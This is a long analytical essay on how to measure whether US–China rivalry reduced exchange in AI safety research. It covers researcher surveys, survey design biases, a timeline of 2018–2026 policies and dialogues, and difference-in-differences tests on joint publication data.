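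The wording of a survey question can change how worried researchers appear to be. When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the median answer was 10% among people with first degrees from Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked what worried researchers most, and about 3% named an existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation.

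Differences between countries can also be large on questions unrelated to safety. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which the median Chinese-educated respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task within 28 years, while the median American-educated respondent expected it within 76. The study also inferred respondents' origin from where they earned their first degree, so it doesn't show what researchers in Chinese laboratories thought.

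No large survey of AI risk among researchers in China appears to be public. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements instead, and found experts in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three scientists, chosen partly because they were among the most vocal on safety. Both sources show that prominent Chinese scientists have these concerns, but neither measures how common the concerns are.

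Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Of these students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 61% thought safe AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. Some of them may become safety researchers, but their answers can't be taken as the views of people already in the field.

### Fear among Chinese-origin scientists in the United States

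*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; final version in *PNAS*, 2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, after federal investigations of scientists with ties to China. The survey covers all sciences, not only AI.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
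| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (past and current grant holders only) | 45% |
| Felt afraid to conduct research | 42% |

Unlike publication data, the survey also gives a reason why people intended to avoid federal grants. Of the 445 who did, 66% worried that their work with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion.

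The percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin academics as a whole. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a nonprofit founded in response to the arrest of an MIT professor, asked its members and 11 professional associations to forward the survey invitation. Nobody knows how many people received it, so there is no response rate. If 10,000 people did, the roughly 850 who reported worrying about collaboration would be 8.5% of them, and many people without such worries might have ignored the survey.

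Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt harmed were more likely to respond, and that respondents who knew the survey's purpose may have tailored their answers to it. Xie and Lin chair the Asian American Scholar Forum's data and research committee, according to the group's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). Two other surveys produced similar results, which is reassuring only if they recruited people differently.

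The Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), written with the University of Arizona, compared scientists of Chinese and non-Chinese descent in a summer 2021 survey. It found significant differences between the two groups, including in their plans to collaborate with China. The survey had 1,949 respondents, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent*. The Committee of 100 is an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, so its name may also have attracted people with bad experiences.

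Distrust of China may also lead some American researchers to avoid Chinese partners, even if they don't fear investigation themselves. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reports that, in the same survey, nearly three-quarters of the scientists of non-Chinese descent wanted the government to be tougher on China over stolen intellectual property, almost twice the rate among their ethnic Chinese colleagues.

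No repeat of Xie and colleagues' survey appears to be public. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Coming Home* cites a later survey in which Chinese students on American science and engineering courses were roughly split between staying and returning, and contrasts this with a "stay rate" of 87% a decade earlier. But Xie and colleagues give the 87% figure for people who had earned doctorates, so the two groups may not be comparable.

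A new survey would also have to separate rivalry from other causes of anxiety. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists of all origins in 2025, after major changes to American science funding. The share who were likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points in six months. Someone who surveyed only Chinese-origin scientists that year could easily have blamed tension with China for a fear that other scientists shared.

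Thinking about leaving is also a poor predictor of leaving. Xie and colleagues counted 298 Chinese-origin scientists in engineering and computer science who replaced an American affiliation with a Chinese one in 2021. That was 52% more than in 2018, but still a very small part of the workforce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States had kept most of the leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who already worked there.

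### How the design of a survey affects the answers

Some choices would distort the results differently in each country.

| Choice | Likely bias in the United States | Likely bias in China |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting only conference authors | Misses company and nonprofit staff who publish on websites | Misses people who publish only in Chinese |
| Writing the survey only in English | Little effect | Favours people who read English papers, so exchange looks more common |
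| Giving weak guarantees of anonymity | People may hide Chinese contacts for fear of an investigation | People may hide foreign contacts or politically sensitive reading from employers and officials |
| Sending it from an advocacy group or a foreign institution | People with bad experiences are more likely to answer | People may ignore it or give only officially acceptable answers |

Who sends a survey may matter a great deal in China. Cognitive Revolution reports that someone told Labenz that some people there see AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down. Those people would be unlikely to answer a survey from an American safety organisation, so the responses would make Chinese researchers look friendlier to Western ideas than they are.

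Two universities, one in each country, could run the survey together and randomly vary which one signs each invitation. Suppose 40% of Chinese respondents invited by Tsinghua report American contacts, but only 25% of those invited by Berkeley do. The difference would show how much the sender affects the results, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

Questions should be about specific actions, because people readily agree with general statements. *Survey*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a Center for Long-Term AI poll of a Chinese sample in which 90.81% supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services, but only 27.4% supported a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Similarly, nearly every researcher might say they value international cooperation, including those who haven't spoken to a foreign colleague in years.

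### Field reports from 2026

Interviews and visits can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about in a survey. In July 2026, Labenz attended the launch of the Tsinghua safety hub, where speakers repeatedly named two Western hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, as their models. The Tsinghua hub plans to host foreign researchers and pay for its students to visit hubs abroad. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. Labenz heard that the hub's money came from neither the government nor the university, but did not learn who had provided it.

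This is good evidence that the hub's founders know and admire Western organisations. The launch was public, so other people can ask the organisers about their plans. But it is easy to praise a foreign organisation in a launch speech, so lists of the hub's visitors over the next few years will be better evidence of exchange with Berkeley.

Labenz's account of the company with an AI agent that follows the American safety debate is harder to check. Labenz heard about the agent in a meeting with senior managers, including the heads of marketing and communications, who had reason to impress foreign visitors. Labenz doesn't name the company, so other researchers can't ask who reads the agent's reports or whether an engineer has changed a model because of one.

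Labenz paid for the flights and hotels but accepted about six meals from hosts. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, which matters more for Labenz's praise of Anthropic's safeguards than for the description of the Tsinghua launch. Labenz also missed some closed meetings between experts, where participants may have been more candid.

The Asia Society's report on the same Shanghai conference is less encouraging about companies. One of its contributors, Alvin Wang Graylin, found that leading Chinese AI developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Like Labenz's, Graylin's sources are mostly unnamed. Several of them argued that American chip restrictions harm safety by leaving developers less computing power for tests. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

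Paul Triolo, another contributor to the report, says Shanghai AI Lab increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. This is compatible with Graylin's account, because Graylin was writing about developers in general and Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institution. Labenz's managers, however, insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. They may have been exceptional, since Labenz had the impression that large, established companies paid more attention to safety than start-ups.

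If Graylin is right, Chinese companies will adopt foreign safety methods mostly when a regulator requires something similar. A survey could test this by asking engineers why they chose a method.

### Five questions for a survey of exchange

The survey should go out in English and Chinese to people who work on AI safety at universities, companies and nonprofits in both countries. In these questions, "the other country" means China for people working in the United States, and the United States for people working in China.

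1. "Which of these ten ideas could you explain to a colleague, and where did you first come across each one?" The list would include American and Chinese ideas, such as Guaranteed Safe AI and the 45-degree law, and one invented term to catch people who exaggerate. The answers would show which ideas have crossed and by what route. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows why familiarity is worth testing. Only 21% of its 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.
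2. "Think of the last five safety papers or posts you read closely. How many had authors working in the other country, and did you read the original, a translation or an AI summary?" This would measure reading that never leads to a citation, and show how much of it depends on machine translation.
3. "In the past year, with how many people working in the other country have you discussed an unpublished safety project, not counting co-authors? How did you meet them?" If respondents reported 120 such contacts and 12 joint papers, there would be ten informal contacts for every joint paper. Repeating the question each year would show whether a fall in joint papers meant less exchange or only less willingness to publish together.
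4. "Did your latest safety project use a method, dataset, test or code from the other country, and why did you choose it?" This would establish actual use, including use inside companies that publish nothing. If most Chinese company engineers mentioned a regulation, that would support Graylin's account.
5. "In the past year, have you decided against a project, a visit or sharing a draft with someone in the other country? Have you done so with anyone in Britain? What was the main reason in each case?" If 30% had avoided contact with the other country and 10% with Britain, about 20 percentage points would probably reflect something particular to US–China relations. The reasons would help separate fear from visa problems, employers' rules and lack of interest.

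People may not answer the last question honestly, even in an anonymous survey. One solution is to give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements, such as "I attended a conference abroad", and give the other half the same list plus "I avoided a foreign colleague because I feared suspicion". Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 for the shorter list and 2.4 for the longer one, about 30% of respondents have avoided a colleague out of fear, but nobody can tell which ones.

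This protection makes the result much less precise. With 200 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A margin of ten points would require about 1,600 respondents, which may be more safety researchers than a survey could recruit.

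## Judging whether rivalry after 2022 reduced the exchange

A survey now could show why AI safety researchers avoid colleagues in the other country, but without an earlier survey for comparison, it couldn't show whether they do so more than before 2022. Judging the effect of rivalry therefore depends mainly on publication data and on knowing when each government acted.

### Restrictions and official contacts

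Some of the measures that could have reduced exchange came well before 2022, and others are too recent to have affected published papers.

| Date | Measure | Routes it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to February 2022 | US China Initiative against espionage | Joint papers, movement of people |
| May 2020 | US entry ban on graduate students and researchers with links to China's military | Movement of people, conferences |
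| October 2022, tightened in October 2023 and December 2024 | US export controls on advanced AI chips | Borrowed methods that need a lot of computing power |
| December 2024 | Renewal of the US–China science agreement with a narrower scope | Joint papers |
| March 2026 | End of CAST's funding for trips to NeurIPS | Conferences |
| June 2026 | US request that Anthropic bar foreign nationals from its strongest models, later lifted | Borrowed models, including their use by Chinese researchers in the United States |
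| October 2026 | US order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products | Government use of Chinese models and tools |
| 16 October 2026 | Draft Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies | Open-weight models, code, unpublished methods |
| 16 November 2026 | Tighter US chip controls, which also cover rented computing power abroad | Borrowed methods that need a lot of computing power |

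The China Initiative at first mainly prosecuted academics, for failing to disclose Chinese ties in federal grant applications, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) reports that after the programme ended, funding agencies continued to investigate foreign influence and universities kept changing their rules on Chinese partners.

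Some limits on travel come from the Chinese side. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid trips to the United States.

Although the chip controls don't stop anyone from writing a paper with a foreign colleague, they could still reduce exchange by leaving Chinese laboratories without enough computing power to reproduce American experiments, or by making those laboratories more secretive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have given Chinese owners of supercomputers another reason to hide them, particularly any with smuggled chips.

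China's draft controls would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26, in AI and other fields, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt academic papers and technology that is already open source, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The controls could therefore delay the release of the largest models without affecting papers or citations. Many safety experiments use much smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Microsoft's study of AI agents.

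Over the same years, the two governments also opened official talks on AI.

| Date | Contact | Outcome | Route it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No decisions or joint statement | Unofficial dialogues, which official talks can make politically safer |
| May 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing | Agreement to start an official AI dialogue | Unofficial dialogues and conferences |
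| 24 September 2026 | White House summit | Launch of the dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Government testing methods, news of how models fail |
| 18–19 November 2026 | Meeting in Shenzhen | Agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Little direct effect on research |

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Geneva talks produced no results. Little else was likely, because the talks were not aimed at technical cooperation, as The Decoder's *US and China to hold AI safety talks* had reported beforehand. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

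*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical announcements from the September summit. The White House called the new body a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

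The part of the dialogue closest to safety research is a planned exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected this exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It would probably produce no joint papers or citations, so it would not appear in the usual counts. It may also not happen. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that past talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

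### Four phases and a peak in 2019

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to identifying a break in 2022. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science database and divided the period into four phases. The last column of this table adds figures on US–China joint work, mostly from other studies.

| Years | Phase | US–China joint work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | Unipolar, Western-led network | From 2008, more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries |
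| 2010–2016 | China's rise and the emergence of two poles | In 2016, Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations (74 technologies, not only AI) |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain | Joint work in AI peaked in 2019 |
| 2022–2025 | Strategic bifurcation | Americans now take part in just over a quarter of China's international collaborations (the same 74 technologies) |

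"Bifurcation" describes the shape of the whole network. Marina Zhang, the lead researcher, told The Wire China that one cluster of collaboration is forming around China and another around the United States. Zhang also said the joint share has been declining in recent years. The study found that China publishes the most papers, but the United States still has more influence because of its position in the network.

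The phases don't show that anything in particular changed in 2022. If the joint share had fallen by half a percentage point every year since 2019, its average for 2022–2025 would be well below its average for 2017–2021, even if the new chip controls had no effect. Zhang and colleagues may be right that political interventions and industrial strategies increasingly shape who works with whom, but a network map can't separate those causes from others.

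The 2019 peak also depends on the database, since it disappeared from Stanford HAI's figures when the 2023 edition revised them. The revised figures show growth of only 2.1% in 2021, the lowest since 2010. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites this as evidence that rivalry had already caused a contraction, but growth was still positive, and 2021 was also a pandemic year. The study's own data are more relevant, because they show that international collaboration made up a falling share of machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2024. The study links this decline to less work between China and the United States.

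Several other studies find that the separation began before 2022:

- Compared with what size alone would predict, the two countries have been diverging since the 2000s, according to Gallo and colleagues.
- Chinese AI papers have had a slightly falling rate of American co-authorship since 2017, as Zhou and colleagues found. International collaboration in AI as a whole kept growing and reached nearly half of all papers in 2020.
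- Across all fields, the number of US–China papers began to drop in 2019, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022).
- Across 74 technologies, joint research also peaked in 2019, as ASPI reports.

Joint work was already falling before the measures of 2022 and later, so anyone who blames those measures has to show that it fell faster after them.

### How to test for an effect

The simplest test compares the numbers before and after a policy. To isolate the policy's effect, an analyst also needs a comparison pair, two countries whose joint work shows what would probably have happened without the policy. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The following numbers for safety papers are invented.

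| | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China joint papers | 200 | 260 | +30% |
| All Chinese papers | 2,000 | 4,000 | +100% |
| US–China papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 6.5% | −35% |
| UK–China joint papers | 100 | 160 | +60% |

If US–China papers had grown as fast as UK–China papers, there would have been 320 in 2025. There were 260, so the estimated effect of American and Chinese policy is a loss of 60 papers, or 19%. Analysts could also report that collaboration rose by 30% or fell by 35%, but neither figure would measure the effect of policy.

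The 19% estimate assumes that US–China and UK–China papers would have grown at the same rate without the policies adopted after 2022. Suppose that in 2017 there had been 160 US–China papers and 64 UK–China papers, and that by 2021 the first number had grown by 25% and the second by 56%. The ratio of US–China to UK–China papers would already have fallen by 20% in four years. A further fall of 19% over the next four years would continue that trend, and the policies may have had no effect.

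Chinese researchers who lose an American partner may find a British one instead. If this accounts for 20 of the 160 UK–China papers in 2025, the number of papers from this comparison pair would have grown by only 40% without the policy. The expected number of US–China papers would then be 280, and the estimated loss would be 20 papers, one-third of the first estimate.

The calculation should also use percentages rather than numbers of papers. In the example, both pairs gained 60 papers, but the American partnership started out twice as large and should have gained about twice as many. Subtracting one gain from the other would miss this shortfall and suggest that policy had no effect.

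#### Choosing the comparison

ASPI's data show how hard it is to find a good comparison country. Britain has also restricted research with China, so comparing the United States with Britain could make the American loss look too small. Britain's national funding agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Italy's work with China has grown steadily since the early 2010s, partly because Italian researchers were short of money after the debt crisis, so using Italy could make the loss look too large. An analyst should compare the United States with several countries and publish each result.

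Studies can also compare individual scientists. Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021, comparing those who had collaborated with scientists in China with those who had collaborated with scientists in other foreign countries. During the American investigations, the output of those with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the other group, especially when papers were weighted by citations. The fall was larger in fields with more US–China collaboration and more funding from the National Institutes of Health, which had led many of the investigations. A general decline in international science is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

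*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) writes a similar comparison as an equation. In simplified form it is:

outcome = β × (Treat × Post) + controls + person effect + year effect

Treat is 1 for scientists in the exposed group and 0 for the others, Post is 1 from 2019 onwards, and β is the estimated effect of the tensions. The person effect removes lasting differences between scientists, and the year effect removes changes that affect everyone. The controls include each scientist's productivity in the same year, which may hide part of the effect because tensions can also reduce productivity. A study of joint papers should use only controls measured before the policy began.

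#### Delay, the pandemic, growth and companies

A paper that appears in 2023 may come from a project that began in 2021, so an analyst looking for the effect of the October 2022 controls should expect little change at first. Dating papers by their first preprint shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Incomplete records for the latest years can also be mistaken for the effect of a new policy.

Faster data have other problems. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examined how often people copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American measures, and compared language-model projects with others. People can copy code within hours of its release, so this method can detect quick reactions. But the study inferred users' regions from the time of day they were active, which can't distinguish Beijing from Singapore.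 ChatGPT also came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and would have increased interest in language-model projects even without them.

To control for the pandemic, the comparison pair should include China. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, long after most Western countries had reopened, so joint work between a pair such as the United States and Britain would recover too early. The pandemic can't fully explain the decline in joint work across all fields, because *Changes in co-publication patterns* found that the decline began in 2019 and was sharper for the United States than for the European Union.

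China's growth affects any rate that has Chinese papers in the denominator. ASPI divides joint work by an average of the two countries' output:

intensity = joint work ÷ √(American output × Chinese output)

The intensity stays the same if joint work and both countries' output all double, but falls by 29% if only Chinese output doubles, even though no partnership has ended. By this measure, US–China work in the 74 technologies is falling back to its 2005 level. Some of that decline must come from China's growth, so the comparison with other countries is more informative than the decline alone.

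Research may also have moved into companies that publish less. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences coauthored by companies and universities rose until about 2020 or 2021 and then fell. If some of those papers were also US–China collaborations, the number of US–China papers would have fallen for commercial reasons. An analyst can check this by repeating the test with papers written only at universities. If US–China papers declined as much in that group, secrecy at companies isn't the main cause.

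### Whether safety research followed the general trend

No published study appears to have compared US–China collaboration in safety research with collaboration in AI as a whole before and after 2022. ETO's dataset of cross-border research has yearly counts of joint papers for both, so a researcher could make this comparison. Its data for the latest years are incomplete, so 2023 and 2024 are the most useful years after the first chip controls.

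The main difficulty is the small number of joint safety papers. Suppose there are about 50 US–China and 25 UK–China safety papers a year, and the analyst combines three years before the policy with three years after it. If the estimated effect were a 19% loss, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% loss to a 20% gain because of chance alone. Adding more comparison countries would narrow this range, but having only 50 US–China papers a year would still limit how precise the estimate could be.

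There are political reasons to expect that safety research was partly spared. Just before the May 2026 summit, the Communist Party's newspaper listed AI safety risks alongside climate change as a shared challenge for the two countries, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. A Chinese scientist can cite such statements when asking permission to work with an American. Even American companies that keep their models out of China want to cooperate on safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) gives Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

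Unofficial dialogues have also become more common, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report from Oxford. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while cooperation between the governments broke down. But governance researchers mostly work with public documents, whereas technical safety researchers may need to share code, model weights or details of successful attacks, which are harder to send to a rival country.

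The same essay also gives a reason to doubt that safety research was spared. It notes that governments have been renaming "safety" institutions as "security" ones, and argues that safety implies a shared danger while security implies an advantage over others. Research on whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons fits either label, and a university's compliance office may well treat it as more sensitive than ordinary machine learning. An investigation into undisclosed Chinese ties would threaten a safety researcher as much as any other researcher.

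Even an increase in joint safety papers after 2022 might not reflect new contact between the two countries. Many AI researchers have moved into safety since then, and some probably brought long-standing foreign partners with them. If two colleagues in Shanghai and Chicago switch from image recognition to jailbreaks, their next paper together adds to the count of joint safety papers. Checking whether the authors had published together before would separate these cases from new partnerships.

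### Policy, other causes and less visible exchange

The evidence that policy reduced collaboration is strong for science as a whole. The drop in US–China collaboration began soon after the China Initiative, before the pandemic, and was sharper than the drop in China's collaboration with Europe. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) also found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that output fell by 8–11% among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, with no similar fall among researchers in China. They conclude that formal policy can't explain the whole pattern and that perceived hostility also discouraged people. The surveys of Chinese-origin scientists are consistent with this.

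AI researchers describe similar pressure. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. Ren's account suggests that some academics avoid contact that is still legal. Ren also reported seeing "very few, if any" US–China collaborations, but that is a personal impression, and WIRED found 141 joint papers at NeurIPS 2025 alone.

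Most of this evidence, however, concerns the years before 2022. The China Initiative, the policy with the best evidence of harm, ended in February 2022. A decline in 2023 could have occurred because the China Initiative kept projects from starting in 2020, rather than because of the chip controls. The studies therefore support the claim that political tension reduced joint research, but not the claim that the measures after 2022 did.

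Part of the decline in joint papers may also reflect changes in the affiliations authors list. *Changes in co-publication patterns* found fewer authors with affiliations in both countries and treats this as direct evidence of political influence. It probably is, since American prosecutors were investigating undisclosed Chinese ties. But a professor who gives up a second post in Beijing can still talk to colleagues there, even though papers that would have counted as joint only because of that post now count as American.

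People who doubt that policy was the main cause can point to the growth of research in China. The Wire China reports that in 2025 authors in China led 40% of the articles from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American computer science publisher, twice the 2020 level. Researchers in China now have many more strong potential partners at home. More of them also spend their whole careers in China, where they are less likely to form American partnerships. Both changes would lower the joint share even if the two governments were friendly.

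Migration is partly a result of policy. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese doctoral students in the United States became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. An analyst who adjusts for migration before estimating the effect of political tension would therefore remove some of that effect. Publishing estimates both with and without the adjustment is better.

Exchange could have continued after 2022 even if joint papers declined. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), written for the research company Digital Science, describes data up to 2024 in which the United States and China remain each other's strongest partners in AI research. Safety research can also pass between the two countries without visas or co-authors. Microsoft and Roblox have trained systems on Peking University's data since 2022, and DeepSeek signed safety commitments in December 2024 that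 closely resemble those made in Seoul. Chinese readers can also have a chatbot translate an American paper on the day it appears.

Some of these routes clearly grew after 2022, but there is no evidence that they replaced what was lost. A downloaded dataset, for example, doesn't include the failed experiments that a co-author would have mentioned. Political tension may also affect what researchers read. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American research less as tensions rose, while American citations of Chinese work stayed the same on average. Citing a paper requires no permission or meeting, so if the same thing happened in AI safety, the decline went beyond joint papers. A researcher could check by comparing how often Chinese safety papers from 2021 and 2025 cite recent American and British work. If citations of American work fell more than citations of British work,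 relative to the number of papers available from each country, political tension would be a plausible reason.
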